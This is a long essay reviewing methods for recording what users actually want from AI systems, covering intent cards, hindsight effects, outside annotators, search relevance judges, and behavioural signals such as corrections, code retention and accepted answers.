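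The appendix calls this effect unavoidable, but researchers could measure it by asking a random half of participants to write notes, then comparing their prompts, follow-ups and satisfaction with those of the other half, who would chat without notes. That comparison isn't possible with ThoughtTrace because every participant had the note buttons. Its conversations had a median of eight turns, compared with two in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which are large collections of ordinary chats. The difference may come from the notes, the ten-minute sessions or the kinds of task people chose.

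### Reports after the output

A researcher can wait until the conversation is over, then ask what the user had wanted. This method takes the least effort, and it can't affect the prompt or the rest of the conversation as long as the user doesn't expect the question. But by then the user has read the output, and may describe something they only wanted after reading it.

ThoughtTrace collected a report of this kind by asking participants after each task, "In that task, what do you expect from the AI chatbot?" Someone who had just received a good packing list might answer "a packing list", even if they had started with only a vague worry about the trip.

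*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) compared criteria that people wrote before and after seeing outputs. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services each worked through three prompts in their field. For each prompt, they wrote criteria for a good answer, then read three models' answers and revised or added to their criteria. Five language models went through the same steps.

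Before seeing any answers, the dietitians and teachers drew on professional knowledge, for instance by setting limits on added sugar. After reading the answers, all the groups, including the models, wrote criteria about features explicitly present in them. Szymanski and colleagues warn that criteria from this stage may fit flawed answers too closely. Their participants had not written the prompts and did not need the answers, so people with a real task might hold more firmly to their original criteria.

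People can even lose track of which output they preferred. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, showed 50 people pairs of AI answers and asked them to choose the better one. Four times per person, the next page showed the rejected answer labelled as their choice, and Wu asked them to justify it. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer for its "specific and accurate information".

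The participants were judging answers to other people's questions, and many of their preferences may have been weak. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. About 40% of participants showed some sign of noticing the swaps, such as mentioning one in a later questionnaire. The fund manager would surely notice if someone replaced two pages with twelve. But if the output used dollars and the researcher asked which currency the manager had wanted, the manager might sincerely answer "dollars".

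*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes a way to detect such changes. Participants told an AI assistant to write a cancellation letter, but in one version of the experiment it wrote a suspension letter instead. The researchers separately recorded what each participant had instructed, what the letter did, and what the participant wanted at the end. A researcher who had only the final preference would count someone who had come to want the suspension as satisfied from the start.

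### When users judge the outputs themselves

Researchers could skip the written record and ask users to judge whether an output is what they wanted. People make mistakes here too, even about their own requests. In *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, Sakai, Tao and colleagues (2023) wrote their own search topics, such as finding the price of a PlayStation 5, and judged which web pages were relevant to each topic. Two outsiders judged the same pages.

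The researchers then looked again at 218 pages that they had marked as irrelevant but that both outsiders had marked as relevant, including at least one who had marked the page as highly relevant. They reversed their own judgement on 102 of the 218, or 46.8%. In their notes on the pages they now considered highly relevant, they often admitted that they didn't know how they had missed them. Other pages were harder to judge, such as one of chicken recipes that might or might not have used chicken breast.

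This doesn't mean that people misjudge half of what they see, because Sakai and colleagues reconsidered only the most serious disagreements of one kind. They also read fewer than ten pages per topic the second time, compared with about 207 the first time, and they knew that outsiders had found these pages relevant. That knowledge may have made them more careful or more willing to agree. The rate also varied between researchers. One reversed 2 of 15 judgements, and another reversed all 4.

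Most of these errors seem to have come from applying an intent to a long list of pages, since the written topics stayed the same. An intent card can reduce such errors by splitting one overall verdict into smaller checks. The manager can still judge the output item by item, and researchers can later ask for a second judgement of a few randomly chosen items. The researchers should hide the first answers and any outsider's opinion, so that a changed answer doesn't merely reflect pressure to agree.

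### Measuring the effects of the card and the output

Researchers can measure both reactivity and hindsight by assigning people at random to three groups:

| Group | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card first | Write the card | Write the prompt | Read the output |
| Prompt first | Write the prompt | Write the card | Read the output |
| Output first | Write the prompt | Read the output | Write the card |

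People in the prompt-first and output-first groups shouldn't know about the card when they write their prompts, so each person can do only one task. If people in the card-first group mention more of their requirements than these two groups do in their ordinary prompts, the card has probably improved their prompts.

The researcher can also compare cards from the prompt-first and output-first groups. If cards written after the output contain more of its features than cards written just before it, the output has probably influenced the record. This check doesn't require anyone to remember what they wanted earlier.

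A small study may not detect the card's effect on prompts. Suppose 40% of users would normally mention a page limit, and writing a card raises this to 55%. With the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most studies that have asked people about their criteria were far smaller.

If filling in the card first changes prompts a lot, the prompt-first order may be better for the main experiment. Users would write their prompts as they normally do and still fill in the card before seeing the output. However, they may repeat their prompt on the card and omit the same things twice. Comparing the prompt-first cards with the card-first cards would show whether they do.

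### Wants are easier to report than reasons

All these methods assume that people can report accurately on their own minds. The best-known challenge to this assumption came from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977. Wu summarises one of their experiments, in which people chose from four identical pairs of stockings and picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. People explained their choices by describing nonexistent differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

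The experiment concerns why people made their choices, while an intent card is mostly for recording what they want. The fund manager needs no insight into mental processes to report that the partners stop reading after page two. The problem applies more to ThoughtTrace, which asked people why they sent each message. ThoughtTrace acknowledges in its appendix that people can report only what they are conscious of.

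Later research suggests that people have more insight into their choices than Nisbett and Wilson's work implied. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports studies in which participants chose between options with several attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained the choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. Between a third and a half of participants also identified their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as chance would predict.

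The results come from controlled settings, and the correlations leave room for error, especially at the lower end. Still, they suggest that rough weights on a card, such as "sources matter more than currency", can be informative. A researcher can check these weights by asking the manager to choose between short descriptions of possible briefs, such as one with sources and amounts in dollars, and one with amounts in euros but no sources. If the choices contradict the weights, the researcher should treat those weights as uncertain. Because the briefs are hypothetical, the manager doesn't see any output from the experiment.

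As another check, the researcher could adapt Wu's swaps by showing users a copy of their card some time after the session, with one entry altered, and asking them to correct any mistakes. A user who corrects a changed page limit but overlooks a changed currency shows that they hold the page limit more firmly. The researcher would have to tell users about the alteration afterwards, and should leave the sealed card unchanged whatever they answer.

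### People who agree to take part

Researchers can record intent only from people who are willing to share their requests and explain them. The participants in ThoughtTrace were mostly frequent users of AI who reported speaking fluent English. People aged 18 to 34 and people with degrees were overrepresented. Jin and colleagues consider the effect of recruitment modest because frequent AI users in general have a similar profile. But similarity in age and education doesn't show that volunteers bring the same tasks as everyone else, or that they are equally good at describing what they want.

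Privacy probably also affects which tasks people choose. In a paid study, they may ask about a holiday or a recipe rather than a medical worry or a dispute at work. The fund manager might be happy to ask for help with a dinner menu but unable to show anyone the fund's investment plans. Prompts for sensitive tasks may leave out the most, since some people will also hesitate to give the details to the model.

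Researchers can reach some of these tasks by leaving the card, prompt and output on the user's computer. The user could mark each item as met or not met, or run a judge locally, and send back only the results. The user can still share the card's hash, which commits them to the card without revealing its text in practice, as long as the software adds a long random string before computing the hash. Without that string, someone could guess a short card and check whether its hash matched. With this approach, though, nobody else can inspect the card for vague or mistaken entries.

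Other checks need only basic records. Researchers can count how many people decline to take part, and ask participants whether they avoided a task because it was private. They can also compare the topics and lengths of participants' prompts with those in ordinary chat logs. If medical questions are rare in the study but common in the logs, researchers can recruit more people who have such questions or give more weight to the ones already collected. Weighting won't help with a kind of task that no volunteer brought. A small first-party sample can still help researchers choose a judge, if they apply that judge only to the kinds of request the sample covers.

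## Can someone else work out the intent?

Many users won't take part in a study, and researchers can no longer reach most of the people whose requests are in existing chat logs. Researchers usually ask other people to read each request and work out what the user wanted, then check whether these readers agree. If they often disagree, some of their labels must be wrong. But agreement shows only that the labels are consistent, not that they match what the user wanted.

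### Searchers and outside assessors

The most direct test comes from web search. Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability and validity of query intent assessments*, pointed out that most research on search intent relied on labels from people other than the searchers. Some researchers had measured how much these assessors agreed with each other, but not whether their labels were right.

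The same group had already collected labels from searchers, as Sappelli, Verberne and colleagues (2012) describe in *Collection and Analysis of Ground Truth Data for Query Intent*. Eleven of their colleagues installed a browser plugin that stored their Google queries. Now and then they labelled queries from the previous 48 hours, leaving out any they wanted to keep private. They labelled 605 queries on seven dimensions. Four of the researchers then acted as outside assessors and filled in the same form, with at least two of them labelling each query. Verberne and colleagues report these average kappas:

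| Dimension | What the label records | Between assessors | Between assessor and searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | The general subject | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Action type | Finding information, doing something online or reaching a known site | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Modus | Text, image, video, map or other | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Source authority | How far the source must be trustworthy | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Time sensitivity | How far relevance depends on the date | 0.48 | 0.14 |
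| Spatial sensitivity | How far relevance depends on the place | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Specificity | One specific fact or general information | 0.26 | 0.05 |

The assessors reached moderate agreement with each other (a kappa of at least 0.4, by Verberne and colleagues' standard) on four of the seven dimensions, but with the searchers on only two, topic and spatial sensitivity. The clearest example of the problem is time sensitivity, where the assessors' kappa was 0.48 with each other but 0.14 with the searchers. A researcher who saw only the first figure would probably accept the labels. The assessors seem to have shared an idea, different from the searchers', of which queries depend on the date.

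The queries contained few clues about what searchers wanted. Searchers wanted images for 33 queries, none of which contained a word such as "image" or "picture". One was "photosynthesis". Only 2 of the 90 queries that searchers marked as highly time-sensitive contained a word related to time. Even among the 331 queries that searchers marked as highly specific, 187 were only one or two words long.

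Some of the low kappas make the labels look worse than they were. Searchers marked 546 of the 605 queries as searches for information. If a searcher and an assessor each gave that label to 90% of queries at random, they would agree about 82% of the time, and with a kappa of 0.09 they would agree about 84% of the time. The assessors may rarely have been wrong about the type of action, but they did hardly better than someone who always answered "informational". The last four dimensions in the table used four-point scales, and if the researchers used ordinary kappa, it counted near misses on those scales as complete disagreements.

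The sample was also small and unusual, with only eleven searchers, all academics. They labelled an average of 55 queries each, with a standard deviation of 73, so a few must have supplied a large share. The assessors had designed the labels and worked with the searchers, which probably made the task easier than it would be for strangers. The searchers may have seen their results before labelling, so hindsight may have affected their answers. A prompt of several sentences also usually reveals more about intent than a search query, though a short one such as "analyse the online education market" doesn't. The exact kappas therefore don't carry over to chat prompts. But the gap between the two columns was statistically significant on every dimension, which is a good reason not to treat agreement between outsiders as a measure of validity.

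People judging someone else's intent may not agree with each other. Lewandowski and colleagues had two crowd workers classify each of 49,919 queries. At least one worker marked the query as commercial in 46% of cases, but both did in only 19%. Their survey of searchers also produced many implausible answers.

### Gold, silver and bronze judges

People who evaluate search engines usually give assessors the narrower task of deciding whether a page is relevant to somebody's search. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of judge. Gold judges wrote the search topic and are experts in the task behind it. Silver judges are experts but didn't write the topic, and bronze judges are neither experts nor the topic's authors. For the market analysis, the fund manager would be a gold judge, a manager at another small fund would be silver, and a crowd worker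 with no investing experience would be bronze.

The three groups agreed poorly about which pages were relevant. The researchers then asked whether this changed which search systems came out best. The usual measure of similarity between two rankings is Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of systems that appear in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number that appear in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that swap order is (1 − τ) / 2.

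*Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016) reports results for 33 topics. System rankings from gold and silver judges had a tau of 0.96 or 0.94, depending on how the researchers scored the systems. For gold and bronze judges, it was 0.73 or 0.66. So replacing gold judges with silver ones reversed the order of only 2% or 3% of the pairs of systems, while replacing them with bronze judges reversed about 14% or 17%.

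Two versions of the paper's abstract draw different conclusions from this. In the one on Microsoft's website, bronze judges "may not be able to substitute" for experts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists the paper under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), a partly different set of authors, and in its version bronze judges may be able to substitute, with some caution. Gold judges are preferred in both versions. A 15% chance of ranking two systems in the wrong order may be acceptable in a first round of tests, but not when choosing between two good systems.

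Palotti and colleagues ran a similar comparison on searches for medical symptoms. Paid medical students had judged web pages for relevance to a case description. Unpaid medical students and laypeople then judged many of the same pages. Where two paid students had judged the same pages, swapping their labels barely changed the ranking of 42 search runs, with a tau of at least 0.90. Using the unpaid students' labels instead gave a tau of 0.64 to 0.81, and using the laypeople's gave 0.67 to 0.75. On one of the three measures, random labels gave 0.60, close to the unpaid students' 0.64.

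The unpaid students tended to judge whether a page matched the words of the query, although their task was to judge whether it supported the right diagnosis. They had the same case description as the paid students. Judges given an intent card could similarly rely on the prompt instead if they find that easier. The unpaid students also had less training and strict time limits, so the lack of pay may not have been the cause.

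### Why stable rankings in search may not carry over to prompts

Rankings of search systems often change little even when judges disagree a lot about which pages are relevant. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) tested this on a widely used set of 43 queries from Bing's search logs. Eight academics who work on search re-judged a large sample of the pages on a four-grade scale, with two assigned to each query.

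The annotators' kappa with the original assessors was between 0.11 and 0.19, depending on the pair of annotators. Their kappa with each other was between 0.19 and 0.27. When the researchers reduced the four grades to relevant or not relevant, kappa rose to 0.28–0.31 with the assessors and 0.34–0.47 between annotators. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of who was searching. For a query about types of dysarthria (a speech disorder) caused by cerebral palsy, one annotator imagined a patient's sibling who was worried about the future. The other imagined someone with medical knowledge who needed only the link between the two conditions, and this annotator rejected nearly every page.

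Even so, the new judgements ranked the search systems much as the old ones had, with a tau of about 0.88 to 0.90, so 5% or 6% of pairs of systems swapped order. This shows that one outsider can often replace another when the aim is to rank search systems. The people who typed the queries took no part, and their judgements might have ranked the systems differently.

Palotti and colleagues cite two explanations from a 1968 study that also found stable rankings. Disagreements mostly concerned borderline documents, and the evaluation covered many queries, so that individual errors could average out. Averaging works only if the errors don't favour one side. Suppose that q_A and q_B are the average scores two prompt formats deserve, and b_A and b_B are the average amounts by which outsiders overrate each one. The measured difference is then

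(q_A − q_B) + (b_A − b_B) + random error

Adding more tasks shrinks the random error but leaves b_A − b_B unchanged. In a search evaluation, every system receives the same query, so an assessor who misreads it judges them all by the same misreading. This has little effect on the ranking unless some systems misread the query in the same way.

The error can favour one side in more ways when researchers compare prompt formats. An outsider who infers the intent separately from a bare prompt and an AI-expanded one will produce two different records of what one user wanted. Writing a single record from the bare prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the outsider may guess, as the model did, that the user is a student. The output from the manager's own detailed prompt will then lose marks for being written for investors. If outsiders make this mistake on most tasks, running more tasks will only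 make researchers more confident in the wrong ranking.

Search evaluations also tend to compare dozens of systems, some much better than others, and the pairs with a clear winner are easy to rank, which keeps tau high. Four prompt formats make only six pairs, so reversing the order of one pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. The formats can also perform very similarly, as the three structured ones did in Peng's third study.

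Parry and colleagues found that the new judgements changed the results for systems based on large language models, or trained on their output, more than for other systems. They suspect that some systems have begun to fit the original assessors' interpretations. The best systems scored 0.78 to 0.80 against the original labels, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. A ranking of pages by the new annotators' average grades scored 0.81. A system that scored much higher might only be better at predicting what one group of assessors would think.

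Wording also has a large effect on how search systems rank. Palotti and colleagues had up to three queries for each medical condition. When they ranked the systems using only one query per condition, the tau with the full ranking fell to between 0.60 and 0.82. One system came second with one set of wordings and twentieth with another. Part of the change must come from using a third as many queries. But an experiment on prompt formats varies the wording on purpose, so it can't rely on the stability researchers found when they varied only the judges.

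### Reading emotions from posts

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared outsiders with authors on another task that depends on what was in someone's mind. In the study, 123 American social media users submitted posts they had written and marked which of 27 emotions, if any, each one expressed. Six other people labelled each of the 729 posts, three who shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three who differed on at least two of these. Five language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also labelled the posts.

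Both people and models agreed with the authors at a kappa of between 0 and 0.45, depending on the emotion. Anger, love and sadness were among the easiest to recognise, and relief was among the hardest. When Li and colleagues merged the emotions into seven broad groups, kappa rose to between 0.15 and 0.6 for people and between 0.2 and 0.5 for models. Verberne's assessors also did better on the broad topic of a query than on most other dimensions. An outsider could probably fill in the subject of the report, the first item on the fund's card, but would have much more trouble with the page limit.

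The models did better than people on most emotions. Averaged across emotions, they detected 50% of the cases that authors had marked, compared with 29% for people who resembled the author and 24% for people who didn't. Most of the models' advantage came from naming more emotions, since when they named one, they were right no more often than the people who resembled the author (38% for both).

The models also agreed with each other more than the people did. Authors marked 6.3% of posts as neutral, while a majority of the models marked only 0.1% that way. A researcher who checked only whether the models agreed would have accepted the emotions they assigned to posts whose authors reported none. These models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones may identify emotions more accurately, but they still can't reliably identify a feeling that left no trace in the post.

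The authors' labels also have weaknesses. Some posts were up to a year old, so authors may have forgotten how they felt. The survey also asked which emotions a post expressed, and its author may have felt different ones. The researchers considered 9.2% of the labels implausible but kept them, because an outsider can't verify what someone felt. If some of those labels were careless, the outsiders were slightly better than their kappas suggest.

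### Adding more outsiders

Researchers often respond to disagreement by averaging more ratings. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* They collected 1,053 ratings of 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Crowd workers read each transcript and rated 18 qualities, such as accuracy and rapport, from the point of view of the person looking for a film.

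In their main model, R is the reliability of a single rating, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between conversations. The rest comes from differences between raters and from random error. The reliability of an average of k ratings is then

R_k = R / (R + (1 − R) / k)

R was 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction, and averaging just over five ratings raised it to 0.69. For how human the recommender seemed, averaging raised R from 0.12 to 0.41. By the same formula, 22 raters would bring that to 0.75, the level the researchers call good.

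R_k approaches 1 as k grows, whether or not the raters are right. Müller and colleagues had no ratings from the people who were looking for films, so their study measures how well outsiders agree but not whether those people were satisfied.

Many of the 18 ratings also rose and fell together. Müller and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a general impression of a conversation influences every rating. It may instead be that good conversations are good in several ways. A halo effect would be a problem for anyone scoring an intent card, because a judge who admires a report may be too ready to agree that it "helps the fund decide". The judge's general impression would have less influence on an item such as "no longer than two pages".

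### What extra context adds

Outsiders might work out the user's intent better if they saw more than the prompt. Unlike the output, extra context can contain information about the user that isn't in the prompt. How much it adds depends on the kind of context.

A demographic profile of the author seems to add little. When Li and colleagues told the models each author's age group, gender and race, the improvement was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. People who shared those traits with the author did slightly better than people who didn't, averaging 0.30 versus 0.28 on F1, which combines how many of the author's emotions an annotator found with how often the annotator was right.

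A user's history should be more informative. Sappelli and colleagues expected a searcher's expertise, past searches and other computer activity to be the most useful clues, but left testing this for later work. An outsider could learn a lot about the manager's usual preferences from three earlier briefs from the fund, each two pages long with a source for every figure. They would learn less about the purpose of this request, and the briefs would mislead them if the manager wanted something different this time.

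The surrounding conversation can help as well. Many of the posts that annotators misread most badly in the emotion study came from Reddit discussions, and the annotators hadn't seen the earlier messages. Later messages may reveal a requirement the user left out, such as a request to cut the report to two pages. But in ThoughtTrace, models guessed users' reactions poorly even though they could usually see the user's next message. A later message can also express a want that formed only after the user read the output.

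Researchers sometimes write the missing context themselves. Malaviya and colleagues did this and found that judges agreed more often, but made-up context can increase agreement without bringing the judges closer to what the user wanted. Parry and colleagues gave annotators fixed descriptions of the need behind three queries. They conclude that a fixed description reduces ambiguity, but their figures compare a difficult query with easier ones, which doesn't isolate the effect of the description.

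A better test, which none of these studies ran, would have users seal their intent cards before writing their prompts. Different groups of outsiders would then try to reconstruct each card, some from the prompt alone and others from the prompt plus a profile, earlier conversations or later messages. Comparing their versions with the sealed cards would show which context helps with which items.

### Whose labels does IntentGrasp contain?

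Developers may prefer to test a model's ability to infer intent on a large existing benchmark. Yin, Li and Carenini (2026) built *IntentGrasp* by combining 49 datasets from 12 areas, including banking questions, customer support, academic citations and propaganda. They rewrote about 2,000 short labels as fuller statements and turned every item into a multiple-choice question. For example, the citation label "uses" became "to use data, methods, etc., from the cited paper". The main test has 12,909 items, and a harder selection called the Gem Set has 470.

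The rewriting made the labels clearer but followed the original datasets' guidelines and kept their judgements about which label applied to which text, so each item is only as valid as its original label. Yin and colleagues record which datasets are synthetic (six are), but not whether the person who labelled a text had also written it. This probably varies between datasets. Few propagandists are likely to have labelled their own articles, so those labels almost certainly record what a reader thought the writer was trying to do.

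The 20 models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which were among the leading models in spring 2026. All 20 scored below 60% on the main test and below 25% on the Gem Set. Seventeen did worse on the Gem Set than random guessing, which scores 15.2%. Yin and colleagues contrast these results with an estimated human score of 81.1%.

That estimate comes partly from how often annotators in the original datasets agreed, which measures reliability rather than accuracy. It also isn't a human score on the Gem Set, which the researchers built from items that every open model they tested had answered wrongly on its first run. Selecting items this way picks out hard questions, but also questions with the wrong answer marked as correct. If 5% of the labels in the main test were wrong, that would be about 645 items, more than the whole Gem Set contains. Even a lower error rate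 would be a reason to doubt that a score below chance shows a failure to understand people.

Training on the benchmark's own examples raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 38% to about 71% on the main test. Yin and colleagues also trained versions that saw no examples from one of the 12 areas, then tested each version on the area it had missed. Those gains were much smaller, from 0.6 to 24 percentage points with a median of about 2. The drop suggests that much of the original gain came from learning the subject matter of particular datasets and the habits of the people who labelled them, though the researchers see the gains on unseen areas as strong evidence that the skill carries over.

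## Does what users do afterwards reveal what they wanted?

People who label someone else's request see only the text, but the user goes on to do something with the output. The fund manager might ask for a shorter version, rewrite a page, close the window or send the brief to the partners. Researchers can record this behaviour without asking anyone to fill in a card, and it comes from the person who had the intent. They still have to infer that intent from the behaviour, and the inference can be wrong for every kind of act.

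| What the user does | What researchers infer | Why they may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a correction | The output missed something the user wanted | The user may have thought of it only after reading the output |
| Edits the output | The user wanted the edited version | People leave faults they don't notice or have no time to fix |
| Abandons the conversation | The output was no use | The user may have found what they needed and left |
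| Accepts an answer | The answer covers what mattered most | It may have been the best on offer |
| Merges code into a project | The code is what the project wanted | Another reviewer might have rejected it |
| Pays for finished work | The work met the client's needs | The client may have settled for less |

### What developers correct and what they keep

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents, AI systems that can edit files and run commands. The developers had installed a tool that links each session to the code they then committed (saved to the project's history), so the researchers could compare what developers told the agent with which parts of its work they kept.

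A language model sorted the follow-up prompts into corrections, rejections, reports that something didn't work, and prompts in which the developer moved on. In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent, developers pushed back in 45.7% of turns. They either pushed back or interrupted the agent in 50.2%.

Two of the researchers labelled 90 prompts independently and reached a kappa of 0.83, or 0.89 when they only had to decide whether a prompt was pushback. Outsiders did much worse at labelling search intent, probably because recognising an objection is easier than working out what someone wants. The small model that labelled the whole dataset matched the researchers' agreed labels on whether a prompt was pushback in only 79 of 100 cases, so the 45.7% is approximate.

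Pushback also doesn't always mean that the agent missed the user's intent. The labelling instructions count "on second thought, skip the tests" as a correction, but an agent that had started on the tests may have been doing what the developer wanted at the time. In another session, a developer asked for an update to a README file, and the agent began running installation commands. The developer interrupted and repeated the request word for word, so a researcher learns nothing new about the intent from that correction. A correction is useful for an intent card only if it adds something the prompt left out. A count of pushback doesn't separate these cases, and neither does a count of follow-up messages like the one in Peng's first survey.

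Developers kept 59.4% of the code that agents wrote. They chose not to commit most of the rest. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found that in 92 of them the deleted code had not reappeared in any form, so most deletions were real rejections of that code.

Keeping code is weaker evidence of what developers wanted. When an agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, developers kept 65.0% of what it produced, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing with it. They may have kept more because the agent's code was better, or because they checked it less carefully. An automated scan found about three times as many new security weaknesses per line in the commits that agents wrote almost alone. Few developers want security weaknesses, so they probably kept some code without noticing what was wrong with it.

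Abandoned work is largely missing from the dataset, because the tool publishes a session only if the developer commits something. A language model gave the sessions in the dataset an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. If a further share *a* of all sessions ended in abandonment and deserved a rating of zero, the true average would be

(1 − *a*) × 73.2

With *a* at 20%, the average falls to 58.6. Nobody knows the real value of *a*. Zero may also be too harsh, because the most common specific request was for help understanding existing code, and a developer who gets a good explanation might leave without committing anything.

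The ratings are also uncertain. When two researchers rated sessions themselves, their intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for numerical scores, where 1 is perfect) was only 0.50. They ranked the sessions in a fairly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.76, but disagreed on how high to score them.

### Complaints, silence and completed tasks

Users also give feedback through their tone. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an internal chat assistant. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash to rate the tone of every prompt that followed a reply. About 7% of all prompts were negative and 1% were positive. The developers could also rate replies with a thumbs up or down, but did so for only 0.6% of turns.

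Two of the researchers then labelled a sample of 150 prompts by hand, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.72. The model's rating matched their final label in 75% of cases. A developer's average tone over four weeks correlated only weakly (0.15) with whether they used the assistant in the next four. Nam and colleagues recommend the method for finding conversations worth reading, but don't treat it as a complete measure of satisfaction.

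About 75% of prompts were neutral in tone, but that doesn't show that all those users were satisfied. Participants in ThoughtTrace privately noted many complaints that they never sent to the model. People can also correct a model politely, which may partly explain why pushback was so much more common in SWE-chat than negative tone was at Google. A researcher can get an item for the card from a neutral request such as "Keep it to two pages". "This doesn't work, fix it now!!!!", one of the Google examples, shows that the developer is unhappy but not what they wanted.

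Tone also depends on what the user believes about the output. Someone may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that contains a subtle mistake.

Some researchers look at the whole conversation and judge whether the user completed their task. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to do this for conversations from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Copilot. To check the labels, two people judged a sample. They agreed with each other on 62% of it, with a kappa of only 0.25. The model's kappa was 0.29 with one of them and 0.12 with the other.

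Conversations that the model marked as incomplete often had no concrete task, such as when a user typed only "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat completion as a sign of how concrete the task was. Their definition also judges completion against the prompt. If a user asks for a description of photosynthesis and the model gives one, the task counts as complete, regardless of why the user needed it. Using these labels as a record of intent would therefore bring back much of the circularity of scoring outputs against the prompt.

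Even accurate labels from WildChat might not apply to typical users. Compared with Bing Copilot, WildChat contains an unusually large share of heavy users, and many of its later conversations look like automated requests built from templates.

### Accepted answers

On some question-and-answer sites, the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. *IPQA* (Kim, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) uses these choices to build a benchmark of 7,730 questions. It relies on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which is that people with limited time and attention take an option that is good enough instead of holding out for the best one.

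People on these sites often explain their question in a longer post. GPT-5-mini read each post without the accepted answer and listed the asker's separate intents. A language model then split the accepted answer into pieces of information and matched them to the listed intents. Only intents that matched at least one piece were kept. These were called "core intents", meaning the ones the asker had prioritised.

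In the paper's opening example, a traveller asks which dishes are typical of western Ukraine. The traveller wants to taste authentic food, find dishes unique to the region, and get practical recommendations. The paper treats the first two intents as core because the accepted answer covers them. But that answer also names three restaurants, which looks like a practical recommendation, so even in this small case, which intents count as core depends on how strictly someone matches the answer to them.

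Satisficing supports a weaker conclusion than the one the benchmark needs. Let N be the set of things the asker needs and C the set of things an answer covers. Someone who satisfices accepts an answer only if

N ⊆ C

That is, everything in N must also be in C. But C can contain much more than N, because whoever wrote the answer decided what to put in it. Kim and colleagues count every stated intent in C as a priority, even those the asker would happily have gone without. If every available answer left out something important, the asker might accept one anyway, and the benchmark would then drop an intent the asker had.

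Rejected answers could narrow this down. If an asker read one answer but later accepted another instead, the first probably lacked something in N. Researchers would need to know which answers the asker had read, and when.

The paper acknowledges that good writing, the answerer's reputation, timing and other people's votes may also affect which answer someone accepts. Nobody checked with the askers what their priorities had been. Two graduate students checked the intents and matches for 400 questions, but they were third-party annotators judging whether these followed from the text. Their results are also hard to interpret. The paper reports that both students gave the top mark in 93.4% of cases on average, but identical marks in only 89.8%. Two top marks are identical marks, so the first figure can't be higher than the second if both cover the same cases.

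The six models tested, all fairly small or old by the standards of late 2026, had trouble predicting core intents from the question alone, with average F1 scores between 0.41 and 0.47. Adding the user's earlier posts lowered the score for five of the six. Adding lists of intents extracted from those posts raised every model's score, to between 0.44 and 0.51. Kim and colleagues conclude that people's past intents help predict new ones. However, the lists also showed the models what the benchmark's labels look like. A fair test of the conclusion would give the models other users' lists, but the study tried only other users' raw posts.

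The longer posts may be a better record than the core intents. The askers wrote them in their own words before reading any answers, so the posts are close to first-party intent cards. Filtering the list by the accepted answer means it is no longer independent of the answers.

### Code that maintainers would merge

Finished work can serve as a reference too. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, tests whether a model can fix reported problems in open-source software projects. For each problem, the maintainers had already accepted a human fix into the project. The benchmark checks the model's fix with the tests that came with the human one. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to select 500 of the better problems, known as SWE-bench Verified.

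In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers would have turned down roughly half of those that passed, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected fixes had bugs or broke other code. Others worked but didn't follow the project's standards, which are standing preferences that a test of the program's behaviour can easily miss.

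To measure the inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged. Without knowing who wrote each fix, the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human ones. So a merge is a noisy record of what a project wants. The maintainers in the study may have been stricter than whoever originally approved the code, and they lacked the automated checks they normally use.

METR corrected for this by dividing the acceptance rate for AI fixes by 0.68. Suppose a share g of the AI fixes deserve merging, and maintainers wrongly accept a share f of the rest. If they accept deserving fixes 68% of the time, whoever wrote them, the corrected rate is

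[0.68g + f(1 − g)] / 0.68 = g + f(1 − g) / 0.68

This can't be lower than g. On those assumptions, METR's correction may make the AI fixes look better than they were, but not worse. However, the agents had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write code that maintainers like better.

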